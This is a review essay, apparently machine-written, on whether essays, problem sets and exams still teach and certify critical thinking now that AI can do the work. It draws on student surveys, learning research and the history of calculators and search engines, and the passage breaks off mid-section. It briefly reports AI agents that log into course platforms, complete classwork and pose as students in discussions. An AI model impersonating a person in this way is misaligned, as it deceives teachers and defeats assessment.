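# Can Graded Coursework and Exams Preserve Critical Thinking When AI Can Do the Work?

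## What graded work is for and what students can now delegate

Teachers set graded work, such as essays, problem sets, projects and exams, for two reasons. Doing the work should teach the student something, and the mark should show other people (the next teacher, an admissions office, an employer) what the student can do. For a long time, one piece of work could serve both purposes, because a student could hardly write a good essay without thinking about its subject. Some students cheated with the help of friends, parents or paid ghostwriters, but they needed money or favours to get that help. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to get an essay on almost any subject in about a minute, often for free. A good mark for unsupervised work therefore no longer shows that the student did the thinking.

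### One essay and its two jobs

Suppose a first-year history student has two weeks to write 2,000 words on whether the printing press caused the Protestant Reformation. The historians on the reading list disagree. To write the essay well, the student has to work out what each historian claims and whether the evidence supports it. For example, towns with presses may have turned Protestant more often, but those towns may also have been richer. The student then has to choose an answer and defend it against the best objection. This is critical thinking, which means judging claims and arguments by reasons and evidence, and drawing conclusions that these support. Much of this thinking doesn't appear in the essay. A student who drops a first thesis because a source contradicts it has learned something that the final draft may not show.

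A lecturer then reads the essay, writes comments and gives it 68 out of 100. Assessment meant to help the student learn, here by writing the essay and reading the comments, is called formative. Assessment meant to measure and certify what the student can do, here with a mark that goes on a transcript, is called summative. The same essay is often both. MIT's committee on AI in teaching (MIT, 2026) wrote that the university's problem sets, long papers, take-home exams and projects let students consolidate their knowledge through practice and also demonstrate it. The committee judged that AI weakens such work in both roles.

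Validity is the degree to which a mark supports the conclusion drawn from it about the student. A 68 on an essay about the Reformation might be good grounds for concluding that the student can weigh conflicting historical evidence, but poor grounds for concluding that they know the dates of the Council of Trent. Because validity attaches to the conclusion, it can change even when the essay question, lecturer and marking criteria stay the same. Essays given a 68 in 2019 and in 2026 may be equally good, but students now have more ways to produce one.

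Cognitive offloading means using a tool or record to reduce the mental effort that a task demands. Students have always done this, mostly without harm. For example, a student might take notes on twelve articles instead of memorising them, which is harmless because memorising them was not the purpose of the task. Offloading becomes a problem when it removes the effort that the teacher set the task to provoke. *Making AI work for students* (2026), from England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, uses the term more narrowly, for the replacement of reading, research, problem-solving and other demanding work by AI. It warns that students can then miss the struggle through which they develop knowledge and skills.

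Delegation, which some researchers call outsourcing or automation, is having an AI system do the assigned work. Augmentation is using AI to explain, question or give feedback while the student still does the work. The history student is augmenting if they ask a chatbot what Luther meant by justification by faith and then go back to the sources, but delegating if they paste in the essay question and submit the reply. Many cases fall between the two. For example, if a student asks for an outline and then writes every sentence themselves, the AI has still chosen the argument, which is most of the work in an essay meant to teach argument.

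### Coursework that AI can complete

Between June and September 2026, the Office for Students and the charity Advance HE spoke with more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions. They concluded that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without demonstrating the knowledge and skills being assessed. They based this conclusion on the conversations and published literature, and did not mark AI-written scripts. The MIT committee went further. It judged that AI can give credible answers to almost any written assignment in MIT's undergraduate curriculum, which it calls famously demanding, including essays, mathematical proofs and programs.

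*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a much harder test, made up of 50 unpublished research calculations collected from physics specialists. It was given to AI agents, which are language models that can search the web and write and run programs. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 a problem, and 46 right without web search. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model with downloadable weights, solved 27 of the problems for about 75 cents each.

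Those were calculations with definite answers, and the team graded only the final result from a single run of each agent. Writing a history essay is a different kind of task, and so is choosing a question worth asking, which Chandra and colleagues found agents still do poorly. But a student's physics homework consists largely of such calculations, and nearly all of them are easier than the ones the agents were given.

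The physicists also ran into the history lecturer's problem. Many of their 50 problems are published calculations moved to a different setting, say from five dimensions to four. Supervisors often give beginning graduate students such exercises because solving them requires searching the literature and mastering the techniques. Chandra and colleagues now think these problems are inappropriate for beginners unless everyone understands that the aim is to work through the problem and that the answer hardly matters. A correct answer no longer shows that a beginner has done the work, though the practice is as useful as ever.

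AI agents can now take on a whole course, not just a single essay or problem set. Most universities run courses through a website such as Canvas, where teachers post readings, quizzes and assignments. In early 2026 Advait Paliwal launched Einstein, an agent that works inside Canvas, according to an Inside Higher Ed article quoted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). Einstein was openly marketed as an agent that would log in and do the customer's classwork, 404 Media reported in *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* A journalist tried it on a free online course in introductory statistics and barely looked at the course website. In less than an hour, the agent completed all eight modules and seven quizzes with a perfect score, though it needed 15 attempts at one quiz.

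This course was an easy target because it was self-paced and evidently allowed retries, but agents can also do the work in courses with a teacher present. In CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper about online courses in California's community colleges, teachers reported that agents can log in with students' credentials and complete quizzes, discussions and assignments, and that the resulting activity looks mostly like a person's. *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), an August article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, summarises a New York Times report on American students who hand entire online courses to agents and spend the time on their phones or on games. The agents go through the course videos and even pose as the student in class discussions. According to the article, AI companies have done almost nothing to prevent this and have ignored teachers' requests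 that agents identify themselves on learning platforms. Perplexity, one of the companies, replied that identification would endanger students' privacy and security.

Building AI into the assignment doesn't help much either. Mills points out in *The time to reckon with AI agents* that when a teacher asks students to talk to a specially made chatbot and reflect on the exchange, a student can have an agent do both. None of these accounts includes a count of how many students do such things.

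### What students mean when they say they use AI

Survey evidence on this has its own difficulties. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the United Kingdom, conducted for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. It found that 95% had used AI in some way during the academic year, and 94% had used generative AI to prepare assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. Only 12% had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

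One could use the same poll to announce that nearly every student cheats or that about one in eight does. Both would be wrong, because "using AI" covers acts that have little in common:

| Act, in preparing assessed work | Share of students who had ever done it |
|---|---|
| Asked AI to explain a concept | 61% |
| Had AI summarise a relevant article | 49% |
| Asked AI to suggest research ideas | 40% |
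| Used AI to structure their thoughts | 39% |
| Used AI to search the internet | 36% |
| Generated text with AI, then edited it before including it | 25% |
| Generated text with AI and edited it with a digital tool | 17% |
| Generated images, audio or other media | 13% |
| Put AI text directly into the work | 12% |

The 94% includes both students who once asked a chatbot to explain inflation and students who have not written an essay themselves in a year. Even a single row can include both augmentation and delegation. The history student loses little by having AI summarise thirty articles to choose the five worth reading. But if the student reads only the summaries of those five, they never see the passage where a historian's argument breaks down, and the purpose of the essay was to have them find it. Editing AI text could mean moving a comma or rejecting the whole argument. Students' most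 common reasons for using AI, improving their work and saving time, are consistent with both kinds of use.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the 12%. The pollsters asked whether students had ever done each thing, so a student who pasted one sentence counts the same as one who pasted essays all year. Students may also underreport misconduct. But some courses encourage or require AI in assessed work, so some of the use in the table was what the course asked for.

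The students had a lower opinion of AI's work than the regulator and the MIT committee did. Some 42% agreed that AI-generated content would get a good grade in their subject, and only 25% of those in the arts and humanities did. The students may know more than committees do about how their markers grade. They also answered in December 2025, nine months before the release of the model that Chandra and colleagues tested.

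There is less data on schools. In the HEPI poll, 51% of undergraduates agreed that they had used generative AI at school before university, up from 44% a year earlier, while 33% disagreed. The figure relies on the memories of people who went on to higher education, and it does not separate homework from other uses. It probably understates what pupils do now, because some respondents left school before the current tools existed.

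### Whether marks measure thinking and whether students do it

AI raises two questions about graded work that are easily confused. The first is whether marks still measure thinking, which concerns validity, and the second is whether students still do the thinking, which concerns learning. In *The perfect storm*, Donaghy and Robinson of the Quality Assurance Agency, a British body concerned with university standards, worry about both. They doubt that assessments are valid when nobody can reliably verify AI use, and they raise the concern that some graduates may be earning degrees without engaging substantively with their studies.

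An assignment can help a student learn even when its grade is poor evidence of that learning. A history student who spends a fortnight arguing with a chatbot, checks its output against the sources and then writes the essay alone has done a great deal of thinking. But if the essay gets a 68, the lecturer can't distinguish that mark from a 68 that a classmate got by pasting in a chatbot's answer. A supervised exam would let the lecturer tell the two students apart, and the Office for Students thinks that such secure assessment will often be the most effective kind, but three hours in an exam hall do not replace the fortnight's work. With low-stakes practice quizzes, the damage is nearly all to learning, because hardly anyone relies on them to certify anything. McMaster University's *Agentic AI*, a guide for teachers, warns that students who let agents do their practice quizzes may look successful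 while they undermine their own preparation for supervised exams.

Both things seem to have gone wrong in one economics course at Brown University. Roberto Serrano, a game theorist who has taught at Brown for more than three decades, gave his 86 students a take-home exam. The class average was 96%, compared with 65% to 80% in earlier years. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* reports that he put the questions to ChatGPT and got nearly identical answers, and that many students had used the same convoluted proof as the chatbot where a more direct one was available. He then made the final a supervised exam in person. Eighteen students dropped the course, nine did not turn up, and the average fell to 48.6%, the lowest in the course's history. Serrano told Fortune (2026) that AI had arrived "like a tsunami" and that silence was the worst way to treat the problem.

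The take-home result is strong evidence that the marks had stopped measuring what the students could do. An average so far below the usual range suggests that the students had also learned less than their predecessors, but this is less certain. The final was a different exam, a fifth of the class had just left, and there was no similar class without AI for comparison. Comparing AI users with non-users elsewhere would not settle the question either, because students who are already struggling may be more likely to use AI.

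Researchers deal with this by running a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a treatment. The groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a difference at the end that is too large to be luck must come from the treatment. Researchers usually state this difference, or effect size, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores in a group are. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American public university, in which access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD among sections of the same course. If grades in a course have an SD of 10 points, that is a drop of 3.7 points, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile.

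Students with access to the tutor also participated much less in the course's online activities, by 0.90 SD, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor displaced things the students would otherwise have done. The study tested access to a tutor, which students could use well, badly or not at all, so the 0.37 is not the effect of delegating coursework. The outcome was a course grade, which reflects learning only to the extent that the grade was valid.

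## How practice, testing and writing build critical thinking

A student who writes the Reformation essay or works through a physics problem set learns by recalling what they have read, attempting an answer, getting part of it wrong, finding out why and trying again. Researchers have studied most of these steps separately, usually with simpler material than a university essay. Their evidence is stronger for memory than for critical thinking.

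### Recalling

Recalling something during a test makes it easier to recall later, which psychologists call the testing effect. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 180 undergraduates a short passage about either the sun or sea otters and four periods to learn it. Some students read the passage in all four periods, while others spent one or three periods writing down everything they could remember, without feedback. Half of each group took a final test five minutes later and the other half a week later.

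| Use of the four periods | Times read, on average | Students' forecast of their memory in a week (1 to 7) | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four reading | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three reading, one recall | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| One reading, three recall | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

Students who reread the passage remembered more of it than the other students after five minutes, but much less after a week. In a similar experiment with 120 students, the rereaders already remembered less after two days. The rereaders were also the most confident that they would remember the passage, so students' sense of how much they have learned is a poor guide. A student who rereads a chatbot's clear explanation several times could easily become overconfident in the same way.

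Critical thinking depends on transfer, which means using what one has learned in a new context, and not just on remembering facts. *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning* (Pan and Rickard, 2018) is a meta-analysis that pools 192 results from 122 earlier experiments with more than 10,000 participants. Compared with rereading or similar exposure, practice tests improved performance in new contexts by 0.40 SD on average, and by 0.32 SD on questions that asked students to apply an idea or draw an inference. For material that students had read but not practised recalling, the benefit was only 0.16 SD, which could be due to chance.

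Transfer was much better when the new question had the same answer as the practice question. For example, a student might practise recalling that "reliability" is the term for the consistency of a measurement, then be asked what a scale lacks if it gives three different readings for the same stone. Transfer also improved when the practice was more demanding, as when students explained an answer in their own words or got feedback that explained it. When both conditions were met, the estimated benefit was 0.78 SD. When neither was met, it was 0.21 SD, and it fell to about zero when Pan and Rickard corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. A quiz on the dates of the Council of Trent will therefore help the history student remember the dates, but it probably won't help them judge an argument about printing presses.

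### Attempting, erring and getting feedback

Educators have long argued about whether students should attempt a new kind of problem before being taught how to solve it. Those who favour teaching first point out that beginners searching blindly for a solution have little attention left for learning. Their opponents reply that an attempt makes students use what they already know and discover its limits, so they understand what the lesson is for. In one version of the attempt-first approach, called productive failure, the teacher deliberately sets a problem that students will probably fail to solve. For example, a class might try to invent a measure of how consistently three footballers score before the teacher introduces the standard deviation.

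Across 53 studies, students who tried problems before the lesson did better on tests of understanding and transfer than students who had the lesson first. The average difference was 0.36 SD, enough to move an average student to about the 64th percentile. Trying first did not affect how well students carried out procedures, and children in the second to fifth grades did better when the lesson came first. The advantage was larger when the teacher built the lesson on the students' own failed solutions. Students therefore probably learn little from errors alone, and much of the benefit depends on someone explaining what was wrong with the attempt. A student who asks for the solution before trying has no attempt to learn from.

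Chi and Wylie (2014), in *The ICAP Framework*, offer a more general account of why doing the work matters. They sort what students visibly do into four modes:

- *Passive:* the student receives information, for example by reading a text silently.
- *Active:* the student handles the material without adding to it, for example by underlining or copying sentences.
- *Constructive:* the student produces something that goes beyond the material, such as an explanation, a comparison of two texts or notes in their own words.
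- *Interactive:* the student does this in dialogue, for example by defending a position against a partner.

Chi and Wylie predict that students learn more with each successive mode, and they support this with laboratory and classroom studies of note-taking, concept mapping and self-explanation. The mode depends on what the student adds. A student who draws a diagram for a physics solution that has none is being constructive, but one who copies the textbook's diagram is only being active. Chi and Wylie acknowledge that visible behaviour is an imperfect guide to thinking, since a student who listens silently may be thinking hard. A finished essay is an even worse guide if a chatbot may have written it.

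### Writing and revising

Writing is the constructive activity that teachers grade most often. *The effects of writing on learning in science, social studies, and mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) pooled 56 experiments with pupils in grades 1 to 12. On average, pupils who wrote about what they were studying learned 0.30 SD more than pupils who didn't write or wrote less. The analysis excluded studies in which the two groups had different amounts of teaching time or covered different content, so the gain is not simply due to more time on the subject.

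One of these experiments combined writing with revising. Clearing House Unterricht's *Learning through writing* (2023), a review from a German university service that summarises education research for teachers, describes a six-week biology course with 73 tenth-graders. All the pupils wrote a 500-word textbook article explaining a topic in biotechnology to younger students. Two of the four classes then wrote a newspaper article that expanded on their first ideas, while the other two spent the same amount of time on worksheets and similar exercises. Both groups got feedback on their writing and could use it. They did equally well on a test after the first article, but eight weeks after the second, the pupils who had written twice were 1.09 standard deviations ahead. This is a very large difference for one extra article, and with only two classes in each group, some of it may reflect differences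 between the classes.

The kind of writing may matter too. According to Clearing House Unterricht's breakdown of the meta-analysis, the average gain was 0.42 SD for argumentative writing and 0.18 SD for writing that only recorded information. Tasks that prompted pupils to reflect on their own understanding produced an average gain of 0.40 SD, against 0.15 SD for tasks without such prompts. These gaps fit Chi and Wylie's account, but only seven studies used argumentative writing, and Graham and colleagues found no statistically reliable differences between types of task. The average gain was also smaller in true experiments, at 0.21 SD. The pupils took tests of science, mathematics and social studies, so the results show that writing helps people learn a subject, which is not quite the same as learning to judge arguments.

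### How researchers measure critical thinking

To find out whether education improves critical thinking itself, researchers need a test of it. One of the oldest is the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, a multiple-choice test on drawing inferences, spotting assumptions and evaluating arguments. In one part, test-takers read a short passage and decide whether a proposed inference is true, probably true, probably false or false, or whether there is too little information to tell. Here is an invented item of this kind:

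> A college offered its 400 first-year students an optional writing workshop. The 100 students who attended averaged 67 on their next essay, and the 300 who did not attend averaged 61.
>
> Proposed inference: The workshop improved the essays of the students who attended.

The best answer is that there is too little information, though many people would choose "probably true". The students chose whether to attend, and the keener or better writers may have been more likely to go, in which case they might have scored 67 anyway. An inference that at least one student who attended scored above 61 would be "true", because a group can't average 67 if everyone in it scored 61 or less.

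People taking the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment read about everyday situations and write their own answers before choosing among supplied ones. They might be asked whether a college should make a workshop compulsory, and what else they would want to know first. The Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA+) is closer to coursework. Students read a few documents of varying quality, write a recommendation based on them, and answer multiple-choice questions. Conversable Economist's *Higher Education and Critical Thinking* (2022) explains that the test's makers intend it to measure generic skills, including problem-solving and written communication.

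Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) jokes that critical thinking is the ability to score highly on the Watson-Glaser. The joke is fair because scores on these tests need to be valid just as much as essay marks do. All three tests supply the relevant material and take an hour or two. None requires a student to notice over a fortnight that a source is missing, track it down and give up a favourite thesis because of it. A student who can spot a bad inference in a test may never look for one in an argument they like. Some students also don't try very hard, because the results usually don't affect their grades.

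### A general skill or knowledge of a subject?

These tests are based on the assumption that critical thinking is at least partly a general skill. The philosopher Robert Ennis defended this view. Some principles hold in every subject, such as the principle that two things can go together without one causing the other. Ennis thought that students could learn these principles in a separate course or as part of their ordinary subjects. The philosopher John McPeck objected in 1981 that all thinking is thinking about something, and that good reasons in one field may be quite different from those in another.

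The psychologist Daniel Willingham took a position closer to McPeck's in a 2007 article on why critical thinking is so hard to teach. He described an experiment in which students read a solved problem about planting a vegetable garden and later tried one about arranging a marching band in rows. Both required the same mathematics, but only 19% of the students noticed and used the earlier solution. People tend to remember that a problem was about vegetables, and they need to know a subject well to see the problem's underlying structure.

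In both the workshop item and the Reformation essay, the groups being compared may have differed from the start. A student who learned to notice this in the workshop item might think to ask how towns with presses differed from towns without them. But to answer, they need to know something about sixteenth-century towns, such as which ones were rich. Edward Glaser, who helped create the Watson-Glaser, similarly concluded in 1941 that the habit of wanting evidence carried over between subjects fairly well, but that skill in reasoning was limited by knowledge of the topic.

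A meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues (2015) gives this middle position some support. They compared separate courses in critical thinking with several ways of teaching it within a subject. All of them worked, and none was reliably better than the others. Teaching improved scores by 0.57 SD on tests tied to the subject of the course and by 0.30 SD on general tests. Part of this gap may exist because teachers wrote many of the subject tests. When only standardised tests are counted, the improvements are 0.40 SD and 0.30 SD.

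The dispute affects what students can safely delegate. If critical thinking were entirely general, a student could learn it in one demanding philosophy course and let AI write their history essays, missing some history but reasoning just as well. If it depends on knowledge, each essay a student delegates leaves them less able to think about its subject. Preparation such as reading the historians and taking notes is then part of learning to think, because it gives the student the knowledge to judge the next claim. Having AI format the bibliography seems unlikely to do much harm on either view. Having AI summarise the main sources is riskier for a first-year student than for a professor who knows the field well enough to notice the summary's errors.

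### What students gained before AI

Before AI, education was building critical thinking, but only a modest amount. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) breaks down Abrami and colleagues' results on deliberate teaching of critical thinking by the quality of the studies. The average gain was 0.39 SD in studies that tested a single group before and after teaching, but 0.30 SD in true experiments. The true experiments are better evidence, because a single group may improve for reasons unrelated to the teaching.

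Most students never take a course designed to teach critical thinking, so the gains over an ordinary degree matter more. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2016) pooled 71 research reports from 48 years. Its main estimate, as summarised in the American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot* (2015), is that four years of college move a student from the 50th percentile to the 72nd, a gain of about 0.6 SD. The gains had shrunk over the decades, perhaps because students were arriving with better skills or colleges were admitting more students who were not fully prepared. Programmes that added special instruction in critical thinking produced no larger gains in the long run. Nursing students, whose programmes stress critical thinking, did no better than others.

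College can't be credited with all of the 0.6 SD. Slate Star Codex points out that most studies of this kind test students when they arrive and when they leave, with no comparison group, and people may get better at reasoning between 18 and 22 wherever they are. One small study by the education researcher Ernest Pascarella compared college students with similar people who had not gone to college and found that the students had an advantage of 0.44 SD. This suggests that college does contribute, but with so few people in the study, how much is very uncertain.

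The best-known pessimists are Richard Arum and Josipa Roksa, two sociologists who followed more than 2,300 students at 24 American colleges for their book *Academically Adrift* (2011). On an earlier version of the CLA+, the students improved by an average of only 0.18 SD in their first two years, and 45% showed no statistically significant gain. Newspapers often reported this as nearly half of students learning nothing. The higher education researcher Alexander Astin objected that one person's score on such a test is a noisy measure, so many students who had improved would not show a statistically significant gain. His objection is a good one, but it applies to the 45% and not to the average, because much of the noise cancels out across thousands of students. The average may be unreliable for a different reason, since students had nothing at stake and may have tried less hard the second time.

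Even after these gains, many students were not strong critical thinkers. Conversable Economist quotes a 2022 OECD report on CLA+ results from several countries, in which 58% of entering students and 47% of those about to finish scored in the two lowest levels. Some of that improvement may have come from weaker students dropping out. Gains also varied by course. *Redesigning a General Education Science Course to Promote Critical Thinking* found that students in a traditional science course made no significant gain in critical thinking, while those in a version built around how scientists test claims improved significantly.

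The baseline is a moderate average gain in critical thinking over a whole degree, probably somewhat below 0.6 SD after allowing for the effect of growing older. None of these studies separates the effect of graded work from the effects of lectures, seminars and arguments with friends.

### What a mark adds

Students could recall, attempt, write and revise without grades, but most would do much less of it. In a review of research on testing, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) distinguish the direct effect of a test, which comes from the act of recalling, from its indirect effects, which come from what the test leads students to do at other times. Students who expect a weekly test study more and spread their studying over the term, when they might otherwise cram before the final. An article from the Association for Psychological Science, *Test-Enhanced Learning*, adds that frequent classroom tests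 seem to reduce test anxiety.

Demanding coursework may work in the same way. In Arum and Roksa's data, students gained more if they had taken courses with over 40 pages of reading a week and over 20 pages of writing in the term. Stronger students may have chosen those courses, but students may also read more when an essay on the reading is due.

A mark can push students to do the work only if that is the easiest practical way to earn it. Doing the work is still the easiest way to earn a mark on a supervised quiz, but no longer on an unsupervised essay.

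## What calculators and search engines did to the skills they took over

Pocket calculators entered classrooms in the 1970s and search engines in the late 1990s. Both made parts of schoolwork easy to skip, and both set off arguments much like the present one over AI. Critics feared that pupils would stop learning whatever the tool could do, while supporters expected them to move on to more interesting problems. Researchers have since found that calculators did far less harm to arithmetic than critics feared. The evidence on search engines is patchier and, for homework, more worrying.

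### Why people offload and what they fail to store

The psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert reviewed the research on cognitive offloading in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016). They start from small everyday acts, such as tilting your head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. They argue that people decide whether to offload by judging how well they would manage with and without the tool, and that these judgements can be wrong. Later experiments reviewed in *Get the unbalance right* suggest that people offload more when a task is demanding and when they have little confidence in themselves. People also tend to offload more than they need to, and to keep offloading out of habit once a task has allowed it.

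*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports that external reminders can cut memory errors by 90% or more in laboratory tasks. The drawback comes later, when the person needs the information and doesn't have the tool.

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured what people gain and lose when they look things up instead of memorising them. They had 172 students copy arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. The original and the copy were never visible together, so a student could either memorise several pictures at a time or keep looking back. For half the students, the original took two seconds to open. These students looked back less and did worse at the copying, but they remembered the arrangements better in a surprise test at the end.

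In a second experiment, students were warned about the test, and those who offloaded more still remembered less. In a third, however, students who had to offload as much as possible but knew a test was coming avoided almost all of the loss. Offloading frees attention, which someone who means to learn can use for learning. These experiments used pictures on a grid in sessions of about an hour, which is very different from studying for a history degree. But they suggest that the harm from a tool depends partly on whether its user has a reason to remember anything.

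### The argument over calculators in schools

The school dispute over calculators was well under way by 1977. *Monograph No. 5*, a collection published that year for mathematics teachers in Alberta, includes an article called "Computational Skill is Passé", advice on buying a calculator, and proceedings of a symposium sponsored by Rockwell, which made calculators. In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the main American association of mathematics teachers, recommended that schools take full advantage of calculators and computers at all grade levels. Supporters of the recommendation hoped that pupils would spend less time on long division and more on understanding problems.

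Some educators also credited calculators with reviving the neglected practice of estimation, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* (1987). A pupil who presses a wrong key gets a wrong answer that looks just as authoritative as a right one, so it helps to know roughly what the answer should be. The SAT, an American college admissions test, allowed calculators from 1994.

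England later moved the other way, at least for young children. *Government bans calculators in tests for 11-year-olds* (2012), a government press release on WiredGov, reports that the curriculum suggested introducing calculators at seven and that 98% of ten-year-olds could use them in mathematics lessons. Education minister Elizabeth Truss announced that national tests for 11-year-olds would exclude calculators starting in 2014. She argued in BBC News' *Government bans calculators from primary maths tests* that relying on them too much had deprived children of a rigorous grounding in mental and written arithmetic. Teaching unions replied that choosing the right tool for a problem is itself a skill, and that a calculator lets a child concentrate on the problem.

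A sample question in Headteacher Update's *Calculators banned from key stage 2 maths tests* shows why both sides had a point. Tickets for a school play cost £2.75, and the pupil has to work out how much money a boy called Dev collects by selling 23 of them. With a calculator, the pupil only needs to see that the problem calls for multiplication and enter the numbers correctly. Without one, the pupil must also do the multiplication, so a wrong answer could come from either step. Removing the calculator therefore changes what the mark shows about the pupil. Terezinha Nunes, an education researcher at Oxford, objected in TES's *Banning calculators in primary schools a 'backward step', academics warn* (2014) that the tests would now put more weight on calculation and less on mathematical reasoning.

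Stacey (2014), in *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn't add up*, describes what happened when a research organisation removed calculators from a popular test for nine- and ten-year-olds. Pupils who took it without calculators scored slightly higher on average than pupils of similar ability who had taken it with them two years earlier. Only two of the 30 questions became significantly harder. Stacey concludes that fears of children depending on calculators were largely unfounded and that banning them from tests may have been a mistake. But the result also suggests that the ban did little harm to pupils' performance on questions like these. Schools had known since 2012 that the ban was coming, so the later pupils may have practised more without calculators.

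### Arithmetic with and without a calculator

Two meta-analyses give a broader answer, one by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) and the other by Aimee Ellington (2003). The first grew out of Hembree's 1984 thesis, *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, which drew 529 effects from 79 reports on pupils from kindergarten to the end of high school. Ellington's included 54 studies. Hodgen, Foster and colleagues compare the two in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (2018), a review for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds research on teaching. The figures below are the average advantage, in SD, of pupils whose lessons included calculators over those whose lessons did not.

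| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, tested without calculators | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, tested with calculators | +0.64 | +0.41 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 | +0.20 |

The second row is impressive but is weak evidence of learning, since pupils who are used to calculators would be expected to do better with one than pupils who are less used to them. The first row shows what pupils could do without a calculator, and there the difference is small in one analysis and absent in the other. On average, using calculators in lessons did not harm pupils' arithmetic. Hodgen and colleagues give more weight to Ellington's analysis, because calculators and pupils' familiarity with them had changed a good deal since the earlier studies, so the safest reading is that calculators did not improve unaided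 calculation either.

Hembree and Dessart found one exception. In Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), pupils who used calculators did worse on tests without them by 0.15 SD, which would take an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 44th. Hembree concluded that sustained use in this grade appears to damage basic skills. The analysis found no such harm in other grades, even though younger children have practised less. This weakens the natural explanation that Grade 4 pupils are still learning long multiplication and division by hand, and a calculator lets them skip the practice. The Grade 4 figure also rests on only seven results, and an analyst who looks at many grades separately may find harm in one of them by chance.

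Other evidence makes luck a less likely explanation. In a 2007 international comparison, ten-year-olds did worse in countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use than in countries that restricted or banned it, but fourteen-year-olds did better where use was unrestricted than where it was banned. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that calculators were responsible. An English study that followed primary pupils found lower attainment both among those who could use calculators on most days and among those who rarely could. Hodgen and colleagues advise against daily use in primary school and recommend more frequent, unrestricted access later.

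How teachers used calculators seems to have mattered more than whether pupils had them. In a project in English primary schools, children had calculators throughout, but their teachers also taught them to calculate mentally by breaking numbers into convenient parts, and expected them to decide sensibly when to use a calculator. The education researcher Kenneth Ruthven later found that the project's pupils understood arithmetic better, were more fluent at it and used calculators less often than pupils from other schools. In those other schools, daily rounds of quick-fire sums had taught children either to calculate quickly in their heads or to give up trying.

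Most of the studies Ellington analyzed tested pupils immediately after the teaching, and too few tested them again later to show whether the skills lasted. The meta-analyses therefore don't show whether years of calculator use make adults worse at arithmetic.

### Search engines, memory and overconfidence

Search engines take over a different job, remembering. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reports four experiments on what people remember when they expect to be able to look something up. In one, students typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who thought the computer would save the statements later recalled fewer of them than those who thought it would erase them, whether or not the researchers had asked them to remember. In another, students remembered where the computer had stored information better than they remembered the information itself. The finding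 became known as the Google effect.

It then acquired a reputation for having failed to replicate, which is only partly deserved. In 2018 a team led by Colin Camerer repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and found no significant effect in the one by Sparrow and colleagues. That experiment tested whether hard trivia questions make people think of the internet, not whether people remember facts, although the Hechinger Report describes the failures as concerning similar memory experiments. Participants named the colour of words such as "Google" and "table". The original students had been slower with the computer words after hard questions, as if the words' meaning had distracted them.

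Betsy Sparrow objected that the replication had shown each word several times, changed an accompanying memory task, and used computer words chosen in 2006, when people still searched with AltaVista and Lycos. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (Hesselmann, 2020) reports another attempt that corrected all three points. After hard questions, participants took an average of 821 milliseconds to name the colour of internet words and 825 for other words. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

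So the claim that we automatically think of Google when stumped looks doubtful, but the claim about memory has held up better than its reputation suggests. Grinschgl and colleagues cite a later experiment in which people remembered word lists less accurately when they expected to have access to a record of them, and their own experiments suggest the same. It is unclear whether this matters outside the laboratory. Forgetting a fact that takes seconds to look up may be sensible, unless one needs the fact to notice that an argument is wrong.

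Search may also make people overrate what they know. In nine experiments reported in 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found that people who had just looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, rated themselves better able to explain unrelated things, such as how tornadoes form, than people who had not. This happened even when their searches had failed to turn up an answer. The searchers also expected their brains to be more active while answering. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding. The students in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment who kept rereading a passage similarly overestimated how well they would remember it, and either mistake would discourage a student from studying more.

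### Homework answers copied from the internet

The closest precedent for delegating coursework to AI comes from ordinary university homework before ChatGPT. Glass and Kang (2020) studied 2,433 students in 12 lecture courses over 11 years. The students answered homework questions online and later took exams that included questions on the same facts and principles. The researchers could then test whether answering a homework question correctly helped a student on the related exam question, as expected from research on the testing effect.

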